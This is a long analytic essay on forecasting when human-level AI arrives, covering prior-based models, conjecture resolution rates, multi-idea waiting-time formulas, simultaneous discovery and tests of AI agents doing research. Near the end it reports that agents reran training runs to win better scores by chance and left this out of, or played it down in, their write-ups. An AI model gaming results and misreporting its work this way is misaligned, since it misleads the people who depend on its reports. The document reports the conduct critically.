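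The other big choice is what to count as a trial. Counting calendar years treats 1960 and 2020 as equal attempts, though far more people were working on AI in 2020. Davidson also counts each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial, and separately each 1% increase in the computation used to develop the largest system. The central estimates for 2036 are 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation. Combining the three, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, gives 8%. The most sceptical inputs give 1% and the most aggressive give 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) summarises the resulting curve as about 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

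If AGI has not arrived by 2025, the report's central estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%, mostly because fewer years are left. In the calendar-year version, six more years of failure, to the end of 2026, lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1/364 to 1/370. But ten years remain instead of 16, so the chance by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%.

This is a problem for anyone who supports premise 4 by pointing to 70 years of disappointment. If AGI always seemed likely to take centuries, several decades of failure are unsurprising and barely change the estimate. Davidson says a very low probability must come mainly from scepticism that predates the research.

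The compute version underestimated how fast training computation would grow. Its central inputs assumed that the largest training run would cost at most $1 billion in 2036 and that computation would become a hundred times cheaper. Compared with GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train, that implies roughly a 22,000-fold increase in training computation over 16 years. Training computation has already grown 10,000-fold since 2020, almost half of that increase, and at the present pace it would pass Davidson's figure in about six months. Most of the trials that this version expected by 2036 have therefore already taken place.

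These numbers are not full forecasts, because the framework by design leaves out how close current systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving. Davidson's later compute-centric model gives much earlier dates. The 8% covers every obstacle to AGI at once, so it is not an estimate for a single missing idea.

The method can still correct the Lindy rule for a single idea. Suppose that in 2017 someone's median estimate of the wait for the next idea as big as the transformer was ten years. After nine years without one, the median further wait is 10 + 9 = 19 years, and there is a 25% chance that the idea arrives within a little over six. Both figures are about twice Alexander's. Davidson makes the same criticism of the argument that a thing that has lasted Y years will probably last another Y. Alexander's "upper bound" therefore holds only if growth in the field makes up for the prior he leaves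 out.

### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Data on real open problems could show whether waits follow the Lindy rule. Mathematics has the best records, because conjectures usually have known dates for when they were proposed and settled. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a project in which the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. To include conjectures that were still open, the team used a standard method from medical statistics, counting each one as unsolved up to its present age without assuming anything about later years.

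The share of conjectures still open fell along a curve very close to an exponential, with a half-life of 117 years. This is the memoryless model again, with a constant chance of about 1 in 170 each year and a mean wait of about 170 years. On this curve, the median remaining wait for a conjecture that has been open for 200 years is 117 years, the same as for a new one, whereas the Lindy rule would give 200 years.

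This is a little surprising, because if some conjectures are much easier than others, mathematicians should settle the easy ones first, and the rate for those left over should decline with age. Perhaps notable conjectures are all about equally hard, or better tools have offset the greater difficulty of those that remain. The sample may also be distorting the curve. People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make long waits look rarer than they are, or remember a conjecture because it was hard, which would make typical waits look longer than they are. The curve also rests on few conjectures at the oldest ages.

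Davidson considered this the least informative of the comparisons for AGI, mainly because proving a conjecture may not be much like developing AI. Problems in AI research can be solved much faster, as Noam Brown found with reasoning models. The conjectures are better evidence about how the chance of a solution changes as a problem ages than about how long the wait will be. They suggest that a problem's age can be a poor guide to how much longer it will take to solve.

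### Whether 2026 broke the pattern

In 2026, several long-standing problems were resolved within months of one another. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. Quanta Magazine reports that on August 1 OpenAI announced ten more advances by its model Astra, including solutions to three other Erdős problems. The Navier–Stokes, Unique Games and Riemann results followed in the autumn.

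A run of successes doesn't prove that the rate has changed, because nobody knows how many problems the systems tried. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao said that models were good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, and described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures." A count of solved Erdős problems is therefore weak evidence of a change. Unreported failures are a weaker explanation for successes on problems that experts had already worked on. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers says that GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

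A fairer test uses a list fixed in advance. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and Grigori Perelman had solved one by 2003. With a 1 in 170 chance per year for each of the remaining six, the expected wait for the next solution was about 28 years. Two of the six, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, were solved in 2026. If the old rate still applied and the problems were independent, the chance of two or more solutions in a given year was about 1 in 1,900. The chance of this happening in at least one year between 2003 and 2026 was still only about 1%.

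The old rate almost certainly no longer describes how quickly famous problems in mathematics are solved. The solutions are also not independent, since one new tool contributed to several at once. The half-life of 117 years remains a fair summary of how quickly people solved these problems without AI.

In Davidson's framework, a change like this calls for a new start date, because earlier failures are little guide to the chance of success afterwards. With the high first-trial probability, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the researcher-year estimate for 2036 from 15% to 25%. If AI has changed the search for ideas in AI research as much as it has changed mathematics, the 37 years since researchers described catastrophic forgetting are weak evidence of a long wait. But we would still need to estimate a new rate, and a few months of results in mathematics are a poor basis for estimating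 one for AI. A missing idea in AI may also lack the precise statement and the way to check an answer that a conjecture has.

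## Modelling the wait for several ideas

If human-level AI needs more than one new idea, the wait depends on how many are missing and whether researchers have to find them in order. For example, they might not be able to study how an AI scientist forms new concepts until they have a system that can remember last month's work. Or the ideas might be separate enough for different laboratories to look for them at the same time.

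### In order or side by side

Suppose every idea has the same constant arrival rate, r, and nobody can start looking for one until they have the one before it. The total wait for k ideas then follows an Erlang distribution, and the chance of having all of them within t years is

1 − e^(−rt) × (1 + rt + (rt)^2/2! + … + (rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

The terms in the bracket cover the ways to fall short, which are finding no ideas, exactly one, and so on up to k − 1. If researchers can look for all the ideas at once, each idea has its own chance of 1 − e^(−rt), and the chance of having all k is

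(1 − e^(−rt))^k

At a rate of one idea per decade, these formulas give:

| Ideas needed | In order, within ten years | In order, mean wait | Side by side, within ten years | Side by side, mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 10 years | 63% | 10 years |
| 2 | 26% | 20 years | 40% | 15 years |
| 3 | 8% | 30 years | 25% | 18 years |

When the ideas must come in order, the search for the second has only the years left after the first is found. When three searches run in parallel, any of them can succeed first, so the first success takes only 3.3 years on average. The second takes another five years and the third another ten, for a total of about 18 years.

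The side-by-side figures assume three full-sized searches, and so three times the effort. If a fixed group of researchers splits up among the three ideas, and people move to the remaining ones whenever a search succeeds, the group still finds one idea per decade and the Erlang figures apply. Searching side by side therefore saves time only if it brings in people and money that could not have sped up a single search. This is fairly plausible now, since investors have funded LeCun's and Sutskever's companies separately to pursue different ideas.

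Needing several ideas in order mostly rules out an early arrival. The chance of success within two years is 18% for one idea but only about 0.1% for three. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) found a similar pattern after splitting AGI into several goals, pursued either together or in sequence. Both versions lowered the chance of AGI in the first decades after 1956, but they hardly changed the estimate for 2036, because they made no assumption about how many goals researchers had reached by 2020. A forecast should therefore depend on how many ideas are left, and the wait could be short even if many ideas are necessary, provided most of them are already in use.

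### When the number of ideas is uncertain

A forecaster who doesn't know k can work out the chance for each possible value and average the results. Hassabis's April estimate gave even odds that no big idea is missing and a maximum of two. Splitting the other half equally between one idea and two, and assuming they come in order at one per decade, the chance that missing ideas are no longer an obstacle after ten years is

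0.5 × 100% + 0.25 × 63% + 0.25 × 26% = 72%

The average number of missing ideas here is 0.75. Rounding this to one gives 63%, which is close to the correct probability, but over a single year it gives 10% instead of the correct 52%. The one-year error is large because there is a 50% chance that no ideas are missing and there is nothing to wait for, which the average does not show.

Uncertainty about how many ideas are missing can also spread a forecast over most of a century. A 2023 forum post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, gives AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40–45% chance in the 45 or so years after that, with a median of around 2075. Its author thinks some ideas are missing but doesn't know how many, so the last of them could be only a couple of decades away.

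*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) builds this kind of uncertainty into an economic model of how expecting transformative AI affects interest rates. In the model, transformative AI needs n breakthroughs, where n could be any number in a fixed range. Each month is a trial that might produce one, with an uncertain chance of success. Maresca counts any arrival more than 60 years away as never. Maresca chose the parameters to match forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus, so the model offers no independent evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

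The households in the model learn each year only that transformative AI has not arrived. Maresca usefully suggests that a later version could let them count breakthroughs as well. If three ideas are necessary, people should be much more optimistic after ten years in which researchers found two of them than after ten years in which researchers found none, even though transformative AI is absent in both cases.

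### One unknown rate behind several ideas

The Erlang formula treats the waits as independent, which is reasonable only if the forecaster knows the rate. Otherwise, a long wait for the first idea is a reason to expect long waits for the others, because the same problems, such as too few researchers or slow experiments, may be delaying them all.

Suppose three ideas must come in order, and each is either easy, with a mean wait of five years, or hard, with a mean wait of 50. A single coin toss could decide whether all three are easy or all three are hard, or each idea could get its own toss. The mean total wait is 82.5 years in both cases. With a single toss, the chance of finishing within ten years is 16%, compared with 6% for separate tosses, and the chance of waiting more than 200 years is 12%, compared with 8%. Very short and very long total waits are less likely when the difficulties are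 independent because easy ideas can partly offset hard ones.

The Lindy rule extends to this case quite neatly. If people have already waited a years, and all the ideas share one unknown rate, averaging over the possible rates gives

P(all k found within t years) = (t / (a + t))^k

Counting from the transformer, so that a is nine years:

| Ideas needed, in order | Chance within four years | Median wait | 90% chance within |
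|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 9 years | 81 years |
| 2 | 9% | 22 years | 166 years |
| 3 | 3% | 35 years | 252 years |

Requiring two ideas instead of one cuts the chance of meeting a 2030 forecast by more than two thirds. Premise 4 therefore looks much stronger if two transformer-sized ideas are missing and one depends on the other. The last column is less believable because it again relies on rates close to zero.

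### More researchers and harder ideas

A constant rate also ignores the growth of the field. If the rate grows continuously at g per year, the earlier formulas still work once rt is replaced by the average number of ideas a search would produce in t years, which is

r × (e^(gt) − 1) / g

If a search starts at a rate of one idea per decade and that rate grows continuously at 20% a year, it produces 3.2 ideas in ten years on average instead of one. The chance of finding three in order rises from 8% to 62%. (Continuous growth of 20% is a rise of about 22% from one year to the next. A rise of exactly 20% gives 54%.) People often leave growth out, though it has a large effect on the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, similarly notes that Davidson's method usually gives later dates than technical models do, but that the gap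 narrows a lot in versions where research inputs grow quickly.

However, the growth that matters is in the rate of discovery, and doubling the number of researchers doubles that rate only if ideas stay equally easy to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that they don't. Keeping up the doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and they found research productivity falling everywhere they looked. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this work, adds supporting evidence from other papers.

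An 18-fold increase over roughly 45 years is about 6.5% a year. Subtracting that from the growth in effort reduces the chance of three ideas in ten years to 35%. Difficulty might also rise with each discovery instead of each year, and this could matter more:

| Assumption | Three ideas in order within ten years |
|---|---|
| Constant effort, equally hard ideas | 8% |
| Effort grows 20% a year, equally hard ideas | 62% |
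| Effort grows 20% a year, ideas get 6.5% harder each year | 35% |
| Effort grows 20% a year, each idea takes twice the effort of the last | 19% |

The chip figures measure the effort behind a steady percentage improvement in one product, so applying them to conceptual breakthroughs in AI is a stretch. But Bloom and colleagues also found that growing research effort had offset the decline in productivity, so exponential growth continued. Alexander similarly argues in Astral Codex Ten that fields gain researchers as their ideas get harder, so the time between new paradigms usually stays about constant. A constant interval would leave the forecast at 8%. Alexander expects AI to advance faster than this, partly because AI systems will increasingly add to the field's workforce.

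Ideas may also speed up the search for later ideas. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models this by assuming that each idea multiplies the quality of AI software by a fixed factor, and that better software shortens the wait for the next idea. If this feedback is strong enough, progress in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. Real progress could not become infinite, but the date is useful for studying how predictable such a process is.

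The uncertainty in the date depends on the size of the ideas. Li and colleagues kept the initial pace of improvement the same, equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months, and varied how much each idea contributed. If each idea improves software by 1%, there is a 90% probability that the date is between 15.5 and 17.9 months away. If each brings a tenfold improvement, that range widens to between 6.9 and 57 months. Variation in the wait for each idea averages out over many small improvements but not over a few large ones. Li and colleagues stress that these figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but the figures help explain why compute-centric forecasts can treat routine efficiency gains as a smooth trend but cannot do the same for a handful of missing breakthroughs.

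### The Median Group's count of past insights

All these models need a value for k. The Median Group tried to estimate the remaining work from history instead. It defined an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that gives a system more ability without using more resources, and it listed the insights behind AI and their discoverers. According to *More Insight Timelines*, the 2018 list goes back to Han Dynasty China. To measure the pace of discovery, the group fitted a straight line to the number of insights since 1945 that it judged at least as significant as the LSTM.

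A straight line means that insights arrive at a steady pace, so the only other input is the share of the necessary insights that people have already found. Leaving out the ones from before 1945, T years of steady discovery that have produced a share f imply a further wait of

T × (1/f − 1)

In 2018, T was 73 years. If people had found 90% of the insights by then, the rest would take about eight years. At 50%, the rest would take 73 years, and at 10%, 657 years.

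Users of the model can enter their own beliefs about f or choose a Pareto distribution, a long-tailed distribution that leaves room for the total number of insights to be many times larger than the number found so far. In the simplified version above, it gives

P(finished within t years) = 1 − (T / (T + t))^α

where a smaller α means a more pessimistic prior. When α is 1, every value of f is equally likely and the formula turns into the Lindy rule with its clock starting in 1945.

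In a review of several models, Epoch AI interpreted this one as giving transformative AI or AGI a 4% chance by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. In the simplified version, an α of about 0.22 gives probabilities within a percentage point of all three figures. That value is a very pessimistic starting point, because it implies a 50% chance that people had found less than about 4% of the necessary insights by 2018.

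Eight people at Epoch AI rated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. The insights model received an average weight of 0.03, with individual ratings from 0 to 0.15, while Cotra's biological comparison received 0.50 and Davidson's priors received 0.28. The review gives no reason specific to the insights model, but notes that the team generally preferred models based on technical detail and that every rater gave most of their weight to Cotra's and Davidson's models combined. It adds that the insights model's results are sensitive to the prior, and that the straight line could be too optimistic if people found the easy insights first, or too pessimistic if more research speeds up discovery.

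In 2026 the low weight looks right, and there are now better reasons for it. If insights accumulated along the straight line, their stock grew by only 11% in the eight years since 2018. Over the same period, AI went from struggling to write a coherent page to solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Most of that improvement came from applying a few ideas at a much larger scale, which a model that counts only insights cannot account for. The earlier lists of missing abilities had the same problem, since a few advances closed several gaps at once.

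Counting insights also ignores how much each one contributes. If each new idea contributed half as much as the one before, the total would never reach twice the first contribution, however fast ideas arrived. A chart of breakthroughs could still show acceleration until they became too small to count. Counting can also understate progress, because some ideas, such as the transformer, contribute far more than the minimum needed to make the list. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) objects more generally that fundamental breakthroughs are so rare, and data on them so scarce, that past trends cannot easily predict them.

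Changing the prior doesn't fix the model. If every value of f is equally likely and 81 years have passed by 2026, the chance of finishing by 2030 is still only about 5%. This doesn't show that few insights remain. AGI has not arrived, so the model's dates haven't been proved wrong, and someone who thinks invention or efficient learning needs a long series of discoveries could still find its long tail reasonable. But they would need evidence about those abilities, because the list of past insights can't support that belief.

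### Combining ideas with compute

As with a single idea, a full forecast takes the later of two dates. With C for the date when enough compute is affordable, I for the date of the last missing idea, and d for the time developers need to turn that idea into a full-scale system,

arrival date = the later of C and I + d

If no idea is missing, the arrival date is C. Forecasters have used this structure before. Epoch AI describes a model of whole brain emulation (the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer) in which the technology arrives when the last of hardware, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience is in place.

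The model includes a delay d because a breakthrough may not help much at first. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that developers have to adapt new algorithms to existing hardware and software. The example below sets d to two years.

The second column gives the chances from a hypothetical compute-centric forecast. The third column uses the earlier mixture of no, one or two missing ideas, with the search starting at the end of 2026. If compute and ideas are independent, multiplying the two columns gives the chance of human-level AI by the end of each year.

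| Year | Enough compute | No idea still missing or being scaled up | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 55% | 27% |
| 2035 | 80% | 66% | 53% |
| 2040 | 90% | 76% | 68% |
| 2050 | 98% | 88% | 87% |

The median moves modestly, from 2030 to about 2034, but the chance of arrival by 2030 falls by almost half. No amount of spending on chips could raise that chance above 55% unless compute also helped people find ideas.

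Compute very likely does help, because researchers with more chips can run more and larger experiments. Rapid progress also attracts money for both chips and research. These links make it more likely that both arrive early or both arrive late, so the chance of having both by 2030 should be higher than 27%. It can't exceed 50%, the smaller of the two individual chances.

If the compute date passes without human-level AI, the mixture's median jumps to a later date. Suppose that by the end of 2030 developers clearly have enough compute for human-level AI, provided that no idea is missing, but they still haven't built it. This rules out the possibility that no idea was needed, which had half the probability. The median then moves from about 2034 to about 2041, even though nothing has gone wrong with the search for ideas. In practice the jump would be less abrupt, because nobody knows exactly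 how much compute is enough, and people who believe in scaling could say that the requirement was higher than they had thought.

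## What simultaneous inventions say about how ideas arrive

Models of how long a breakthrough will take need an arrival rate, but they don't explain what determines it. If breakthroughs depend on rare individuals, the rate may stay low for decades until the right person takes up the problem. If they come when ideas are ripe, the rate may stay close to zero for a long time and then jump. An idea is ripe when the knowledge and tools it depends on are in place, so that someone is likely to find it soon.

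The main evidence for ripeness is multiple discovery, in which different people or groups find the same idea independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. If each idea needed one particular mind, such coincidences should be very rare.

### Three collections of cases

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton studied 264 cases in 1961 and argued that every discovery is potentially of this kind. On this view, the discoveries that only one person made are the ones that need explaining. Often other people had been looking for them too, but stopped when they learned that someone had already succeeded.

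Merton still thought genius mattered. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he treats a great scientist as the equivalent of many lesser ones, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. Losing a genius would then delay an idea without preventing it. He also warned that historians rarely know how many people worked on a problem and failed. Nobody can therefore say how many researchers it takes to make a discovery likely within a given time, and with too few, the discovery may be "anything but inevitable".

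In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), the legal scholar Mark Lemley examines 15 famous technologies, from the steam engine to polypropylene. He concludes that nearly all came from several inventors working at about the same time, gradual improvement, or both. The exceptions were mostly accidents, such as penicillin and vulcanised rubber. The photocopier was the only deliberate invention he found that nobody else had come close to making at the time.

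One of Lemley's explanations is that an input suddenly becomes cheaper. If batteries became much cheaper and lasted much longer, several inventors would soon build portable versions of devices that had needed a power outlet. Computation is such an input for AI.

### Multiples without inevitability

Chance alone would produce some coincidences, so a list of them can't show that discoveries are inevitable. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed this reply in 1978. Suppose 100 people look for an idea independently over some period, and each has a 1% chance of finding it. On average, one person succeeds. With many searchers and a small chance for each, the number of discoverers, k, follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ:

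P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

With a mean of one, this gives:

| Discoverers | Share of ideas |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 18% |
| Three | 6% |
| Four | 1.5% |
| Five or more | 0.4% |

With a mean of one discoverer per idea, 37% of ideas go unfound during the period, and about 42% of those found have more than one discoverer. A historian sees only the ideas that people found, and could easily conclude from the many multiple discoveries that discovery is inevitable. That conclusion would be much closer to the truth with a mean of three, since only 5% of ideas would go unfound.

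Merton's cases give a rough estimate of the mean number of discoverers per idea. They include 179 discoveries with two discoverers and 51 with three. In a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the ratio of three-discoverer cases to two-discoverer cases is μ/3, so the mean is about 0.85. That implies 43% of ideas go unfound. But the same distribution predicts only about two cases with five or more discoverers, and Merton had 17.

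*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports a similarly long tail in Simonton's collection of 1,434 cases, in data on protein structures and in citation data. One explanation is that some ideas are riper for discovery than others. If half of them average 0.2 discoverers and half average 1.8, the overall average is still one, but the share with five or more discoverers rises from 0.4% to 1.8%, and the share that nobody finds rises from 37% to 49%. Discoverers may also influence one another, which would break the assumption that they work independently.

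The team concludes that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. Its citation data can't establish this, because the sample consists of influential papers and leaves out ideas that nobody had. The method counts papers as simultaneous discoveries if later papers cite them in place of the same earlier work. One of its examples pairs Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA with Franklin and Gosling's, but Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data. The method can also miss real simultaneous discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that if one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, the standard index of disruptiveness can make the citing paper look like a continuation of the other.

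In 1986, Simonton simulated several versions of the chance process. They all produced the same distribution of multiples but differed in how many ideas nobody found, which is the number a forecaster most needs.

### How often ideas have a second discoverer

Lists of multiples are also biased, because their compilers went looking for multiples. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to count multiples within a whole field. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. A near-complete record of work on protein structures gives 2.9%.

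The management scholar Michaël Bikard used an algorithm to find "idea twins", pairs of papers that report the same discovery, by searching for papers that are repeatedly cited together inside the same brackets. It found 10,927 pairs, many of them printed back to back in the same journal issue. These pairs account for under 0.1% of the 29.3 million papers in the database, but the method misses many twins because it needs several citations and access to the text of the citing papers. The pairs are therefore better suited to studying what happens to the same idea when different people discover it than to estimating how common simultaneous discoveries are.

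If an idea has a 2–3% chance each year of being found by someone else, the chance that nobody else finds it within 20 years is 54–67%. This seems to count against Merton's view, but Clancy notes that important ideas attract far more people. The most popular group of similar proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance each year of being found by someone else, the chance that nobody else finds it within 20 years is 12%.

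Researchers already regard continual learning and learning from little data as important problems, and companies are spending heavily on them, so the higher rate seems more appropriate. But Clancy thinks discovery is most fragile for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Even a famous problem can have a solution that looks unpromising at first, so few people try it. The mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years despite asking everyone in America who might know the answer. When the Cold War ended, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

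### Whether they found the same thing

Critics also object that many supposedly simultaneous inventions were different inventions. Lemley wrote that William Sawyer and Albon Man had invented the incandescent light bulb before Edison improved it. Howells and Katznelson replied that Sawyer and Man's lamps lasted only a few hours and that the courts found their patent invalid. In Howells and Katznelson's view, a later inventor may supply the missing ingredient that makes a whole field possible. Lemley (2011) answered in *Lemley Responds* that his point was about inventors who build on one another's work while also racing each other.

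Whitty (2014) recounts in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* that the historian Thomas Kuhn raised a similar doubt about the conservation of energy. Kuhn thought that only the parts of the theory appeared at around the same time, and that scientists soon put them together. This objection is weaker in mathematics, where people can compare exact statements. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved a central theorem about which problems computers can solve efficiently, and Leonid Levin, in Moscow, found a roughly equivalent result.

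A timeline forecast depends on when a version that works arrives. Researchers have proposed remedies for catastrophic forgetting for decades, so continual learning is certainly a familiar idea. The missing idea may still be whatever separates those proposals from one that works in a large model, just as something separated Edison's lamp from one that burned out in hours.

### Simultaneous discoveries in AI

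Several people discovered backpropagation. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described the general method in 1970 without applying it to neural networks, and Paul Werbos made that connection in his 1974 thesis. In 1985 and 1986, David Parker, Yann LeCun and a team led by David Rumelhart all published versions for training networks. The cluster around 1985 fits the view that ideas arrive when a field is ripe for them, but Werbos's thesis shows that this idea was available at least a decade earlier.

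Variational autoencoders are a cleaner case. These networks compress data into a small set of random variables, from which they can generate new examples. Random draws are an obstacle to backpropagation, because the algorithm needs to know how a small change in a weight would change the output. The solution is to write each draw as

z = m + s × ε

where ε is random noise from a fixed distribution, and the network produces the mean m and the spread s. Backpropagation can then adjust m and s as usual. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted this method in December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind posted essentially the same one less than a month later. Neither group could have copied a finished paper from the other in that time.

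Reasoning models look like another case of simultaneous invention, though the inventors were less independent. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it disclosed that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length, but kept the details secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model in November. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot, both published accounts of how they had trained reasoning models. Both companies mainly rewarded correct final answers and did not use the elaborate search over intermediate steps that many researchers had expected to need.

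DeepSeek and Moonshot already knew that the approach could work, so they faced much less uncertainty than OpenAI had. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. Their success is therefore weak evidence that somebody else would have found the idea in 2024 without OpenAI. It is better evidence that several companies had everything else they needed to use the idea once it had been shown to work.

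### Ideas that came late or only once

A team at Google published the transformer in June 2017, and nobody is known to have produced the same design independently at that time. But a month earlier, a team at Facebook had published a translation system that also avoided reading text one word at a time, though it used convolutional networks. Without Google's paper, the field might have spent some years improving that alternative.

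Hardware alone doesn't explain why the transformer appeared when it did. Google trained the larger version in its paper for three and a half days on eight graphics chips. Eight of the best consumer graphics chips of 2010 could have done the same calculation in about three weeks, though their smaller memories would have caused trouble. The transformer came within about a year of its last major component, a 2016 method of stabilising training. This timing fits quite well with the view that inventions arrive once their components exist, but the last components to arrive were ideas.

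Backpropagation, which uses centuries-old calculus, is a much worse fit. A network with nine weights can learn "exclusive or", a simple logical rule that a single-layer network cannot represent. Training it for 1,000 passes through the four examples takes roughly half a million arithmetic operations, which a large computer of 1960 could have done in under a minute. Researchers could therefore have tested the idea about 25 years before it became widely known.

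Being able to test an idea doesn't always give people a reason to care about it. Whitty describes a theorem in algebra that two mathematicians proved independently in 1979, although most of it was in a book from 1870. One suggested explanation is that the theorem had little use until a much larger classification project made it valuable. Backpropagation had a similar problem, since 1960s computers could only train networks that were too small to be very useful.

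### Ideas that wait for compute

Convolutional networks show how cheaper computation can make an old idea practical. LeCun was training them to read handwritten digits in 1989. Graphics chips became much easier to program for general calculation in 2007. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland won image-recognition contests with networks trained on such chips, and a team in Toronto won a larger contest by a wide margin in 2012. This case closely resembles Lemley's battery example.

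Compute can also make an idea discoverable. Chain-of-thought prompting helps large models much more than small ones, so researchers who tried it on 2018 models would probably have seen no benefit and dropped it. GPT-3 users found the trick within months of the model's 2020 release, and Google researchers published it as a general method in January 2022.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has a similar threshold. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being right, the model gets a correct answer to reward on only about 6% of problems. If each has a 5% chance, it gets one on about 96%. A team that tried the method on the weaker model would have reason to think the idea was bad, even though the model just wasn't good enough yet.

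For ideas like these, the wait for the idea includes a wait for compute. Suppose an idea shows its value only in models trained with 100 times today's computation, and that finding it then takes a year on average. If training computation grows fivefold a year, models reach that threshold in just under three years, and the mean total wait is just under four. If growth slows to twofold a year, the mean total wait is more than seven and a half years. A forecaster who treated the wait for the idea as independent of the wait for compute would underestimate how much a fall in AI spending could delay the idea. Failures from before models reached the threshold are also almost no evidence of how long the search will take afterwards.

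Expensive experiments also reduce the number of people who can search for new ideas. Whitty suggests that "big machinery" makes simultaneous discovery in mathematics less likely, because few people can use it. If testing an idea takes one of the largest training runs, only a handful of companies can try. Even if the idea is ripe, those companies may all prefer to use their chips for something else.

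The best evidence against this link with compute would be a missing idea that researchers could have tested decades earlier. Learning from little data is a good place to look for one, because many experiments need only small networks. Vakde's small transformer, trained from scratch on Chollet's puzzles, cost 67 cents to run, and any university could have afforded an experiment of that size ten years ago. If somebody finds a rule that lets such a network learn as efficiently as a person, the obstacle will have been the missing idea, and growth in compute would be a poor guide to when similar ideas will arrive.

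## Whether AI systems can find the missing ideas

AI below human level might still find the missing idea, or help people find it sooner. Sam Altman suggested this in 2026, when he bet on another architecture as important as the transformer. "So I would go look for where I can find a mega breakthrough," he said. Marcus quotes the remark and adds "with AI's help" in square brackets, so those words are Marcus's summary. Marcus calls the remark a "significant retrenchment" because Altman had said 14 months earlier that "we now know how to build AGI as it's usually understood".

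It is a retreat only if Altman thinks AGI needs the new architecture. He could consistently believe that current methods are enough to reach AGI and that a better architecture would get there sooner or more cheaply. Still, if AI can help with the search, premise 4 is doubtful even if Marcus is right about the gap, because the gap might not last long.

### Reinventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the most direct test so far, in which Epoch AI had agents try to match a recent human invention they had never seen. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) and a strong existing method to beat. Without internet access, they had to think of ideas, write the code,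 run the experiments and decide what to try next.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. But its version made training much slower, so it achieved only 15% of the gain in the same training time. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get better scores by luck. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point across runs, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up. A company that relied on these agents to search for ideas would have to check every claimed discovery itself.

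Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better, but SDPO was in their training data. Astra rebuilt part of it without attribution. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several bad experiments. Neither matched the original result. Fable 5.1's failure is more worrying for the prospect of AI finding a breakthrough, because an agent that drops a good idea after a few poor runs will miss the breakthrough even if it comes up with the idea.

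SDPO is only one method, chosen because it had worked. Most human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably fall short of it too. But an idea as important as the transformer should be much harder to find than SDPO, so these scores give little reason to expect the same models to find one.

### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions that people had already answered in papers not yet public. One was about controlling the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was about designing a detector that warns when new data no longer resemble the data a model normally handles. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus rented chips. The researchers who wrote the papers graded its work on a conference scale from 1 to 6 and rejected both attempts, with scores of 2 and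 1.

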